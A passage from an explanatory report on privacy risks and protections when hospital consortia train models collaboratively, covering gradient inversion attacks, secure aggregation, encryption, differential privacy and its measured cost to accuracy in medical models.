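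This approach depends on the server being unable to work out the missing parts, and the second network's updates still come from patients' records. None of these methods sets a limit on what any attacker could learn from an update, so a hospital that uses one is relying on tests against the attacks its designers tried.

### Would a hospital consortium be exposed?

The main attacks depend on different conditions, and a consortium is likely to meet some of them.

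| Attack | Conditions a consortium would often meet | Conditions it would often not meet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, as Valadi and colleagues tested it | The server has the model and sees each hospital's update | One patient per update and a single training step |
| SPEAR++ | The server can follow the protocol, and each scan has more pixels than the update has patients | A wide, fully connected first layer, which most image networks lack |
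| Attack by Diana and colleagues | The data are tables, and the network is fully connected | A server that alters the model, a hospital that does not check it, and, for complete recovery, one gradient from all of a hospital's data each round |
| ARES | Medical images, ordinary batch sizes and an unchanged architecture | A server that alters the model, a hospital that does not check it, and a network of only four layers |

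Valadi and colleagues think that people often mistake success under favorable conditions for practical risk. They point out that the basic method of gradient matching has hardly changed in seven years, and they think attacks have improved mostly because researchers assumed simpler networks, smaller images, outside knowledge or a dishonest server. A consortium can reasonably expect gradient matching to fail if it trains a modern image network on large batches, with several local steps and a server that follows the protocol.

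Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi conclude that researchers have underestimated the leakage, and Gong and colleagues agree. Their argument is strongest when the network has fully connected layers near the input and hospitals send one gradient per round. Hospitals hold much of their data in tables, and fully connected networks are a common choice for tables. Diana and colleagues used census records, but a table of patients' ages, blood tests and diagnoses has the same form. Medical image classifiers fall between the strongest and weakest cases, because many are small, and the few tests on medical images also used small networks.

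A consortium can lower the risk by choosing its network carefully, training for several steps between updates and inspecting the parameters it receives. It is harder to judge how long these measures will remain adequate, because exact recovery is still improving, although progress in gradient matching may have stalled. The 2024 version of SPEAR was too slow for updates covering 24 records. SPEAR++ recovered batches of 150 small photographs in 2025, and by September 2026 the peeling attack could recover nearly all of 128 photographs from ImageNet, a much more demanding collection.

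## What do encryption and differential privacy guarantee in collaborative training?

Cryptography and differential privacy come with proofs, unlike pruning or rounding updates. Cryptographic methods stop the server from reading any single hospital's update, while differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result. Federated learning includes neither by default. Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* that keeping data in place reduces exposure but does not by itself provide a formal guarantee.

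### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the participants' updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google designed a version for mobile phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016). Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 9. A and B share a mask of 4, A and C share a mask of 3, and B and C share a mask of 2.

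| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +4 +3 | 12 |
| B | 7 | −4 +2 | 5 |
| C | 9 | −3 −2 | 4 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The server receives 12, 5 and 4, which are useless individually, and adds them up to the correct sum, 21.

Masks this small would still give the server a rough idea of each update. In the real protocol, the participants draw masks from the whole range of possible values and let the totals wrap around, like hours on a clock. If the range is 0 to 99 and A's masks add up to 97, A sends 2 instead of 102. A is then equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99, whatever its update was, so the number it sends carries no information about the update.

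An update can contain millions of numbers, and each needs its own mask. Instead of exchanging all the masks, each pair of participants agrees on one short secret and feeds it to a random number generator, which gives both the same list of masks. For 1,024 participants with about a million numbers each, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that a participant sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. Hospitals can mask their patient counts too, because the server needs only the total number of patients and the weighted sum of the updates.

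The protocol also has to work when a hospital drops out. If C's connection fails after A and B have sent their numbers, the server's total is 17, which is the correct sum of 12 plus the masks 3 and 2 that C's number would have canceled. To prepare for this, each hospital starts by splitting the secret that generates its masks into pieces and giving one to each of the others. A set number of pieces is enough to rebuild the secret, and any fewer reveal nothing about it. The remaining hospitals send the server their pieces of C's secret, which the server uses to work out the masks and subtract 5.

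But C may just have been slow. If its 4 arrives a minute later, the server, which now knows C's masks, can calculate 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Each hospital therefore adds a private mask and splits it into pieces too. For each hospital, the others will give the server pieces of either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

A malicious server could tell A that C has dropped out and tell B that C is still there, hoping to collect both kinds of piece. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by requiring the server to get pieces from two-thirds of the participants instead of more than half, or from four-fifths if the server can also read the memory of some participants. A consortium of three or four hospitals would then have little or no room for dropouts.

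Overhead is a bigger concern for phones than for hospitals, because ten thousand phones form about 50 million pairs and four hospitals form only six. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding the masks of missing users as a major bottleneck. SecAgg+, a later version of the original protocol, pairs each participant with only some of the others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduced the server's overhead from the order of N² to N log N, where N is the number of participants.

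### What the sum and the model still reveal

Even with masks, a participant can subtract its own contribution from the sum. With two hospitals, each can therefore work out the other's update, and with three, any two can work out the third's by pooling their updates.

The security guarantee is that the server learns only what it can work out from the sum, but the sum can reveal a lot. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a phone keyboard model in which certain parameters change only if someone has typed a particular word. The server can work out from the sum that at least one person typed it, but not who. That is good protection among 10,000 phones, but if only four hospitals take part, a sign of a very rare diagnosis must have come from one of those four.

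The server can also attempt gradient inversion on the sum, and a malicious server can keep the hospitals' contributions separable, as in the ARES attack.

The finished model is the same as it would have been without masks, apart from rounding, so it is just as open to attack.

### Encrypted calculation and secure hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. Each hospital encrypts its update, and the server combines the three encrypted numbers into one that decrypts to 21. If only the hospitals have the decryption key, the server does not learn even the sum. But a hospital with the key could read another's update by intercepting it, so the consortium may want to split the key among its members. The method also requires much more computation than masking. Bonawitz and colleagues rejected schemes based on the Paillier cryptosystem, which can add encrypted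 numbers, because they require so much computation.

Secure hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read. The hospitals send encrypted updates that only the program running there can decrypt, and the program releases only the sum. Before sending anything, the hospitals can request a signed statement from the processor identifying the program it is running (remote attestation). They must trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a flaw in the design. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest such hardware for a smaller task, the exchange of keys at the start of secure aggregation, when a malicious server could pose as each participant to the others. Hospitals need this less because they can verify each other's identities in ordinary ways.

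### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy protects the result by adding random noise during training. The same data can then produce many different models, and one person's record has only a limited effect on how likely each of them is. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

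Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here e is about 2.718, and ε is the privacy budget. Suppose S is the set of models that would lead an insurer to reject a certain patient, and training without her record produces a model in S 10% of the time. If δ is zero, adding her record can raise that probability to at most about 11% when ε is 0.1, and about 27% when ε is 1.

The δ term allows small violations of the limit. To hide who took part, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, consider it necessary to keep ε around 1 and δ no larger than one divided by the number of records. In practice, δ should be far smaller, because a procedure that picks one of 1,000 patients at random and publishes her whole record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001.

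Two datasets can "differ in one record" in two ways. One may have a record that the other lacks, or both may be the same size with one record replaced. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* that the choice affects how much noise a given ε requires. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so ε = 1 under the first definition can mean ε = 2 under the second. Two hospitals that both report ε = 1 may therefore offer different protection.

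Differential privacy guarantees a patient that anything that happens to her because of the model would have been almost as likely if she had withheld her record. This holds whatever an attacker already knows and whatever method he uses, including methods not yet invented, because nothing he does with the model afterward can weaken the guarantee.

Differential privacy does not guarantee that a model will reveal nothing about a patient in its training data. An attacker could still use a differentially private dosing formula to guess the patient's genotype from her warfarin dose, because the formula would have been much the same without her data. It also does not normally hide facts about a whole hospital, such as how many of its patients have HIV.

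### How sure can an attacker become?

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain woman took part in a study, or odds of 1 to 99. If the definition of differential privacy covers adding or removing a record and δ is zero, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. For ε = 1, they could rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of 2.7%. The table gives the highest probability the attacker could reach, starting from 1% and from even odds.

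| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

The limit that differential privacy places on what an attacker can learn grows exponentially with the privacy parameter ε, so the guarantee is much weaker at ε = 8 than at ε = 1. These limits describe the worst case, and a real attacker may learn much less.

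When δ is above zero, these limits can fail, but rarely. Sørensen and colleagues give a formula that converts a guarantee with δ into one with a slightly larger ε and a small chance of failure. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the limit for the attacker who starts from 1% is 2.9%, and it fails with a probability of at most 0.014%. In their simulations with noise drawn from a bell curve, the limits failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theory allows.

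A single pair of ε and δ is also a crude summary of a noisy release. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, instead use a curve that gives the lowest miss rate an attacker could achieve at every false-alarm rate. They applied this to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau released with ε = 10.6. By a standard calculation from ε and δ, an attacker trying to infer something about a person could improve on a blind guess by more than 99 percentage points, while the curve limits the improvement to 52 points.

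For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues put the improvement below 0.001 percentage points. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because always guessing "healthy" is already right for 99.99% of people. Even an attacker who identified every patient would improve on that by only 0.01 points.

### Training with clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. Each step works as follows:

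1. The hospital includes each record in the batch with a fixed probability q, such as 1%.
2. It calculates the gradient for each record separately.
3. It clips the gradients by shortening any that are longer than a chosen length C to exactly C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise from a bell curve to every number in the sum. The standard deviation of the noise is C times a number σ, called the noise multiplier.
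5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and uses it to update the model.

Suppose the clipping bound C and the noise multiplier σ are both 1. One patient's gradient is (1.5, 2.0), which has a length of 2.5, so the hospital clips it to (0.6, 0.8). Another's is (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5, so it stays unchanged. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise happens to be (0.7, −1.1), the hospital uses (1.6, 0.1), which resembles neither patient's gradient.

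Clipping prevents any one patient from changing the sum of the gradients by more than 1, so the noise has to hide only a change of that size. Without clipping, a patient with a very unusual record might produce a gradient of length 500, and ordinary noise would not hide her. The noise stays the same size when the batch grows. If 1,000 patients' gradients point in roughly the same direction, the sum may be hundreds of times larger than the noise in any one parameter, and the model can still learn.

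Every step reveals a little more, so the hospital has to account for all of them together. Hayes and colleagues give a rough formula for T steps:

ε ≈ q × √(T × ln(1/δ)) / σ

With q = 0.01, σ = 1, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, ε is about 3.4. Quadrupling the steps would double ε, and doubling the noise would halve it. In practice, developers use software that calculates a tighter limit.

The accounting assumes that the attacker sees the noisy result of every step. This suits federated learning, where participants receive a merged model in every round. The privacy budgets of separate projects also add up. If one patient's record went into all eight of the Cancer AI Alliance's pilot projects, and each trained its model with ε = 1, her total could reach 8, enough to raise the confidence of the attacker in the table from 1% to 97%.

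### Who adds the noise?

In a consortium, the server can add the noise, each hospital can add its own, or the hospitals can generate it jointly. Suppose four hospitals clip their patients' gradients and send the sums, and that hiding one patient's contribution requires noise with a standard deviation of 10.

| Arrangement | Noise from each hospital | Noise from the server | Noise in the total | Whom a patient must trust |
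|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | 0 | 10 | 10 | Her hospital and the server |
| Each hospital on its own | 10 | 0 | 20 | Her hospital |
| Jointly, under secure aggregation | 5 | 0 | 10 | Her hospital, and the others to add their share |

Independent noise partly cancels out, so four amounts of 10 add up to 20, not 40 (the squares add, and 4 × 10² = 20²). Likewise, four amounts of 5 add up to 10. When each hospital adds noise separately, the extra noise grows with the number of hospitals. With 100 hospitals, the total would contain ten times as much noise as with a trusted server.

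A trusted server gives the most accurate model for the least effort, but it sees every update before adding noise, so patients have no protection from the server. Joint noise, where each hospital adds a share, avoids this problem and loses accuracy only through rounding, which secure aggregation requires because it works on whole numbers. Each hospital's share of the noise is too weak to protect its patients, so they depend on secure aggregation's masks to hide the hospital's update until it is part of the sum.

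The protection from joint noise also depends on the other hospitals. Hospital B knows its own noise and can subtract it, which leaves a total of 8.7 instead of 10. If each hospital adds 5.8, any three together provide enough. Joint noise works best when hospitals send a sum after every step. If a hospital trains for many steps before sending anything, one patient can influence all of them, and the hospital usually has to add the full noise itself at each step.

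When hospitals do the clipping and add the noise themselves, a malicious server gains very little by altering the model. Whatever parameters the server sends, no patient's contribution can exceed the clipping length, and the privacy accounting already allows for an attacker who chooses the worst parameters.

### One scan, one patient or one hospital

Differential privacy protects whatever the hospital counts as one record, called the unit of privacy. Suppose a patient has ten mammograms, and the hospital treats each as a separate record with ε = 1. Removing her from the data means removing ten records, each of which can multiply the attacker's odds by up to 2.7. Her limit is therefore ε = 10, even though the hospital could truthfully report ε = 1. An attacker who initially saw a 1% chance that she took part could become 99.6% sure.

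A hospital can protect each patient, rather than each scan, by sampling patients instead of scans, combining the gradients from all of a patient's scans in a batch, and clipping the result once. If she has been to two hospitals in the consortium, they can't combine her gradients this way because neither knows about the other's records. If both use ε = 1, her total privacy loss is bounded by ε = 2.

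The right unit to protect is harder to define for text. Kulynych and colleagues note that a person's sensitive information can appear in many documents on the internet, so developers of language models may only be able to protect one document at a time. The limit then applies to each document, not to the person. Hospital notes have the same problem, and a patient may even appear in a relative's file.

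A consortium can also treat a whole hospital as the unit of privacy, by clipping each hospital's entire update and adding enough noise to hide it. This protects every patient, however many scans she has had there, as well as confidential facts about the hospital, such as its mix of patients.

The noise is hard to overcome because a consortium has so few hospitals. With C and σ at 1, the noise added to a model with a million parameters has a total length of about 1,000. The clipped gradients of 1,000 patients can add up to a length of 1,000, but the clipped updates of four hospitals can add up to no more than 4. Phone networks do not have this problem because each update combines so many phones, about 10,000 of 10 million in Bonawitz and colleagues' example. Each phone also takes part only rarely, so the same noise uses up less of its privacy budget, a benefit that four hospitals taking part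 in every round do not get.

### Why a large budget can still protect a scan

Under differential privacy with ε = 8, an attacker may become almost certain that a woman took part in a study. The same guarantee can still prevent him from reconstructing her mammogram, because she either took part or didn't, but there are an enormous number of possible mammograms.

Balle and colleagues, who used a model and all but one of its training records to recover the missing one, also proved a limit on such attacks. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the attacker's chance of success is at most e^ε times the chance that the best guess without the model would succeed. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants the four digits of a license plate in a photograph and has one chance in 10,000 of guessing them without the model.

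| What the attacker wants | Without the model | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she took part, from even odds | 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 99.97% |
| A four-digit number | 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 30% |
| A ten-digit number | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 in 67 million | 1 in 3.4 million |

With ε = 5, the attacker can be nearly certain whether she took part but has very little chance of recovering the four digits.

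Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2023) conclude in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* that the privacy budget ε a hospital can tolerate grows with the logarithm of the number of values the secret could take. They equate ε = 1 for protecting membership with ε of about 23 for protecting a ten-digit number. But at ε = 23, Balle and colleagues' upper limit on an attacker's chance of reconstructing the number is already 97%, so a hospital should use a much smaller ε.

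Secrets with few possible values get much less protection. Without the model, an attacker can guess a patient's VKORC1 genotype with a 36.7% chance of success. At ε = 1, multiplying that chance by e gives an upper limit of almost 100%. Multiplying the odds by e instead gives a tighter limit of 61%, if the guarantee covers replacing a record.

A consortium can get a tighter limit by calculating how much the secret affects the particular model. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi did this for a linear warfarin model with noise added to its parameters. With ε at about 2, their limit on the attacker's success was only about 43%. This limit covers only what the patient's own record adds to the model, not what her dose reveals.

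For numerical secrets, an attacker may be satisfied with a close guess. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) therefore sets a minimum for the attacker's average error. For a value between 0 and 100, such as an age, an attacker facing ε = 2 will typically be off by about 20, even if he can tell who took part with 88% accuracy. This version of the limit applies only to unbiased estimates, which are right on average for every possible age. An attacker who knows that most patients are in their sixties can do better by guessing 65 every time.

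Hayes and colleagues showed that ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction. They considered an attacker who has narrowed a record down to ten candidates, so that a blind guess succeeds 10% of the time. For 100 steps of DP-SGD with ε = 4, the upper limit on the attacker's success rate was about 20% when each step used 1% of the records and about 35% when it used nearly all of them. The best attack they tried succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, respectively. A consortium that wants to prevent reconstruction should therefore calculate this limit for its own training settings.

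In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) derive a limit on how accurately an attacker can reconstruct training images. They compare the number of bits that training can leak about an image with the number an attacker would need to reconstruct it. They assume the attacker sees every intermediate model, knows every other training image, and knows what such images generally look like. Without the model, the attacker's best guess would be the average of all possible images. At ε = 8, the attacker's typical error per pixel is at least 68% to 75% of the error of that guess, depending on which of four image datasets they used. For photographs of celebrities' faces at ε = 16, the minimum was 51% per pixel and 59% on LPIPS, a measure designed to reflect how different two images look to people.

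A reconstruction with half the error of an average face may still be accurate enough to recognize someone, and the limit does not show whether it is. The limit also applies to the average error over all records, so an attacker may reconstruct some people's images more accurately. The proof assumes that records are independent, but ten scans of the same patient are not.

A consortium could reasonably accept a larger privacy budget if participation is public and only the scans are secret. In a study of a rare cancer, taking part reveals the diagnosis, so the budget has to be small enough to hide who took part. Even in a general screening program, where each scan may be labeled only as cancer or no cancer, a budget of 8 could prevent an attacker from reconstructing the scan but leave the label almost unprotected.

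## Does differential privacy stop inversion in practice, and what does it cost?

In their 2014 warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues also tested whether differentially private versions of the dosing formula would hide patients' genotypes, which differential privacy does not promise, and whether doctors could still use those versions to dose safely. They trained 100 models with each of two methods at each of five privacy budgets (ε = 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100), with δ = 0.

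### Private warfarin formulas

One method, the functional mechanism, adds noise to the total squared error that linear regression minimizes. With a single parameter w, that total is a × w² − 2b × w + c, where a, b and c are sums over the patients' records, and it is smallest at w = b / a. If a is 10 and b is 5, w is 0.5. The mechanism adds noise to the sums before finding the minimum. If the noise changes a to 8 and b to 7, w rises to 0.875. If it brings a close to zero, w can become very large.

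The other method groups patients with similar features, adds noise to the number of patients in each group, and generates artificial patients from these noisy counts (a private histogram). Anyone can then fit a formula to the artificial patients.

With the functional mechanism at ε = 1, an attacker guessed VKORC1 correctly only about 5 percentage points more often than someone who always guessed the most common genotype. When ε was 1 or less, the attacker did no better on patients in the training data than on patients held back from it. At ε = 5 the attacker did better on the training patients, and by ε = 20 the private formulas gave little more protection than the non-private one.

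The histograms leaked more at every budget. The attacker's accuracy reached nearly 63%, above the 58% he got with the ordinary formula. He could count how often each genotype occurred among artificial patients who resembled his target, so he no longer had to assume that features such as race and genotype were unrelated. He also did better on training patients at every budget, even 0.25. The guarantee permits this, because at ε = 0.25 a guess that would be right 50% of the time without a patient's record can be right up to 61% of the time with it.

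### The simulated trial

To find out what the noise would do to patients, Fredrikson and colleagues simulated a 90-day clinical trial. They drew patients from the 853 they had held back and started each one on warfarin in three ways:

| Days | Standard care | Ordinary formula | Private formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10 mg a day for everyone | Twice the predicted dose | Twice the predicted dose |
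| 3–7 | Adjustment by clotting tests | Same, scaled to the prediction | Same, scaled to the prediction |
| 8–90 | Adjustment by clotting tests | Same as standard care | Same as standard care |

A model of the body's response to warfarin predicted each patient's clotting time from the doses. The researchers then used published statistics to convert clotting times into daily risks of stroke, bleeding and death, and added these up over the 90 days.

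At privacy budgets (ε) of 5 or less, both private methods increased these risks by as much as 26% compared with standard care, except that histograms with ε above 1 did not significantly increase bleeding. At ε = 20 and above, the private formulas reduced the risk of stroke and death but no longer hid the genotype. Fredrikson told the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery that the researchers "couldn't strike a balance" between privacy and patient safety.

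Standard care starts everyone on the same dose, so it reveals nothing about anyone's genes. A clinic that cared about both safety and privacy would therefore have done better with standard care than with a private formula at ε = 5. The 26% is a relative increase in a simulation where the three groups differed only in how they began treatment.

### A better formula that was easier to invert

Part of the problem was the functional mechanism. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2018) tested a simpler method, output perturbation, on the same data and in the same simulated trial. This method fits the formula without noise, then adds noise to the finished parameters. The noise has to hide the largest change that replacing one patient could make to the parameters. Wu and colleagues kept that change small by capping the parameters' size and penalizing large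 ones. Having more patients also reduces it, because each one then affects the parameters less. If the penalty stays the same, doubling the number of patients halves the noise.

With this method, the formula was almost as accurate at ε = 0.1 as one without privacy protection, and its estimated risks of death, stroke and bleeding were much lower than the functional mechanism's. But the attack also worked better. The table compares the methods at ε = 0.2.

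| Method | Mean squared error of the dose prediction | VKORC1 guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Functional mechanism | 22.57 | 35% |
| Output perturbation | 1.82 | 45% |

The second row comes from a version whose settings depended on the training data, which breaks the privacy guarantee. A version with settings fixed in advance was about as accurate and as easy to invert.

At small privacy budgets, the functional mechanism's formula gave an attacker no advantage over always guessing the most common genotype, which is right for 36% of patients. The attack works only if the formula's predicted doses are roughly right, and the functional mechanism protected genotypes by making those predictions inaccurate, which also left the formula of little use to doctors.

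Wu and colleagues turned this into a general argument. If the best possible formula can be inverted, and inversion gets easier as a formula's error approaches the best possible, then any private method that gets closer to the best formula at the same ε must eventually be easier to invert. More data has the same effect. When they trained on 90% of the available data instead of 10% at ε = 0.5, the error fell from 5.05 to 2.9 and the attack's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%.

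For a dosing formula with a few features, it is reasonable to assume that inversion gets easier as the model's error falls. The assumption is less safe for images, because anti-adversarial training produced face-recognition networks that were accurate but hard to invert.

### Private neural networks

Two of the attacks on neural networks also worked on privately trained models. The first is in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, where Jayaraman and Evans retrained their hospital and census models with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The white-box attack picked out Hispanic patients in the Texas data about as precisely as before. On the census data, when the attacker had 5,000 similar records, its precision for Asian respondents rose from 0.85 to 0.88. Private training had raised the average correlation, from 0.29 to 0.38, between ethnicity and the ten units that the attacker watched.

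Noise can badly reduce a model's accuracy without weakening the attack. The private Texas model named the right surgical procedure for only 30% of patients, yet the attack on it worked as well as ever.

Jia and colleagues wanted to attack face-recognition models trained with differential privacy, but found it hard to train useful ones. They used handwritten digits instead, with privacy budgets down to ε = 0.1. Their attack beat a reconstruction from public data alone at every budget, and it sometimes did better at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 1. They suggest that private training discourages a model from learning individual images and so may encourage it to learn what each class has in common. But the class for the digit 7 contains many people's handwriting, so reconstructing a typical 7 does not expose any individual writer.

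### What the guarantee had promised

None of these results violates the guarantee, which limits what a person's own record adds to a model but not what the model reveals about people in general. Wu and colleagues measured their attack on patients they had held out of training. Private training could not have protected those patients, because their records were not in the training data. In the 2014 study, the attacker's advantage on training patients, which is the part differential privacy covers, disappeared from the private regression at privacy budgets of 1 or less.

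The early pessimism was therefore half right. Fredrikson and colleagues found a conflict between safe doses and private genotypes. Better methods keep doses safe while protecting the privacy of who took part, but they cannot stop people from using an accurate formula to infer a patient's genotype from her dose. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting access to the model in such cases.

Face recognition is an awkward case because all the photographs in a class come from one person. The 1,000 celebrities in Jia and colleagues' face experiments had about 30 photographs each, so ε = 0.1 for each photograph would mean an ε of about 3 for a celebrity's whole set. A hospital could instead hide each employee's face from an attacker by protecting all of that person's photographs as a single unit with a small ε, but the model would then behave almost the same as if it had never seen employee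 17, and so could not recognize him at the drug cabinet.

### Reconstructing private scans

Differential privacy does cover the reconstruction of a particular scan, because that depends on the scan being in the data. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, measured both the protection and its cost on three datasets:

- RadImageNet has more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, which the model sorts into 165 categories.
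- HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. The model decides whether a lesion needs immediate treatment, as about one in five did.
- MSD Liver has only 131 CT scans, on which the model has to outline the liver and any tumors.

The table shows how well the models performed. For the first two datasets, the score is 0% for random answers and 100% for perfect ones. For the liver scans, it measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one.

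| ε | RadImageNet | Skin lesions | Liver | Liver tumors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 15.6% | 42.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 37.5% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| 20 (32 for RadImageNet) | 70.0% | 42.8% | 79.1% | 5.6% |
| 1 billion (1 trillion for RadImageNet) | 70.8% | 52.0% | 91.2% | 29.7% |
| No privacy | 71.8% | 51.7% | 91.6% | 28.4% |

Training with differential privacy at ε = 8 lowers a model's score by three points when the training set has more than a million images. A model trained on 131 scans at the same ε can still find the liver, but a surgeon could not use it because it almost never finds a tumor, which takes up a tiny part of the scan.

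Ziller and colleagues then calculated an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success. Their worst-case attacker already has the scans and only has to work out which one the model was trained on.

| ε | RadImageNet | Skin lesions | Liver scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00% | 0.03% | 1.66% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 1.22% | 17.96% |
| 20 (32 for RadImageNet) | 13.18% | 22.30% | 74.24% |
| 1 billion (1 trillion for RadImageNet) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

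Small datasets get weaker protection here too. The limits assume an attacker who starts with a blind guess among the images, which has a one in 131 chance of being right for the liver data but one in 10,015 for the skin photographs. The privacy budget multiplies that starting chance. The limits are lower if the attacker does not already have the target image and must decide whether a reconstruction is genuine. For the liver scans at ε = 8, the limit drops from 18% to 3.7%.

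Finally, they ran a real attack, in which a malicious server adds two layers to the front of the network, makes the hospital train on one scan at a time, and divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient. They counted a reconstruction as a success if it scored above 80% on a standard measure of image similarity. The attack recovered nearly every image without differential privacy and none with it, at any budget in the table, even a billion.

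Even so weak a guarantee can stop the attack because clipping limits the length of the whole gradient, while the noise affects every number in it. If a gradient has 10,000 numbers, one for each pixel of an image, and is clipped to length 1, a typical number in it is about 0.01. On that scale, the noise added to each number for the skin photographs at ε = 1 billion had a standard deviation of 0.02, about twice the size of a typical number in the gradient.

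This protection depends on the attacker making poor use of the updates he receives. Ziller and colleagues judged each image by its best single reconstruction, but a server that sent the same altered model 100 times, and could tell which updates came from the same scan, could average them. Averaging would cut the noise tenfold to 0.002, well below the signal. No theorem rules this out, because the calculated limit at that budget is 100%.

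The study's preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), called its attack a sufficient test for all current scenarios. The journal article claims only that real attackers are probably less powerful than the one it tested, and warns that future attacks may come closer to the limits. It still concludes that training on sensitive data with no differential privacy at all is negligent. That is sensible advice, because a huge privacy budget reduces accuracy very little, but a hospital that follows it is relying on tests against known attacks, as it would with pruning or rounding. A budget of a billion also gives no protection against membership inference.

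Attacks on finished models give similar results. According to Ziller and colleagues, Balle and colleagues tested an attacker who knows every training record but one, and found that reconstruction failed with privacy budgets about as large as the number of values in a record. For an image of a few hundred pixels, that means an ε in the hundreds.

### Accuracy in other medical models

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies that appeared up to March 2025. It concludes that models often remain clinically acceptable at ε of about 10, especially for imaging, but often lose a lot of accuracy at ε of about 1. The table gives four of its examples.

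| Task | No privacy | Moderate budget | Small budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 89.7% | 87.4% at ε = 7.9 | 84.0% at ε = 0.5 |
| Abdominal CT (AUC) | 99.7% | 99.3% at ε = 8 | 92.0% at ε = 0.5 |
| Speech disorders (accuracy) | 99.1% | 95% at ε = 7.5 | 88.3% at ε = 0.9 |
| Skin lesions (accuracy) | 69.1% | 61% at ε = 10 | 43% at ε = 3 |

Much of the difference between studies comes from pretraining, in which a model first learns from other data and then adapts to the private records. In one chest X-ray study, private models trained from scratch failed to learn useful features, while pretrained ones stayed accurate. Ziller and colleagues trained all their models from scratch because they knew of no good public dataset for pretraining, so a hospital that has one can probably expect to lose less accuracy. If the pretraining data is itself private, the model could leak those records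 instead.

Collaboration also reduces the accuracy lost to privacy. Ziller and colleagues found the smallest loss on the largest dataset, and consortia are formed to create larger datasets. In another X-ray study in the review, which tested models on patients from other institutions, accuracy was almost the same without differential privacy as at ε = 1. Noise may reduce accuracy less when a model has already lost some in moving to a new hospital.

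### Small groups of patients

Differential privacy can make a model less accurate for a few patients with little effect on its average accuracy. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition, that clipping limits each patient's gradient to a length of 1, and that the noise added to each parameter's summed gradient has a standard deviation of 20. The other 990 patients can contribute several hundred to that sum, so the noise hardly affects what the model learns about them. The 10 can contribute at most 10, which is half the standard deviation of the noise.

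The evidence on whether this happens to particular groups of patients is limited and mixed. Only five of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed compared groups by age, sex or race. In the study of speech disorders, private training harmed some age groups more than others. A large study of X-rays and CT scans found no link between a group's size and its loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell most for difficult diagnoses, and some underrepresented groups did better with stronger privacy. Most studies compared groups at only one privacy budget, and almost none looked at combinations such as older women.

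A consortium can check this by reporting results for each group at several privacy budgets. Pooling also helps, because four hospitals with 10 such patients each would have 40 together, and the noise needed to hide any one of them would not grow.

### Choosing a budget

Researchers often use ε = 1 and ε = 8 because earlier researchers did, and Ziller and colleagues call their own choice arbitrary. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, the large study of X-rays and CT scans, treats the exact value of ε as a policy decision. Technical work can inform that decision by showing how likely an attack is to succeed and how well the model performs at each value.

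A consortium that has to hide who took part needs a small privacy budget, and may need more patients or a simpler task to make the model useful. If it has to hide only the scans, it can choose the largest budget at which the calculated limit on how well an attacker could reconstruct them is acceptable.

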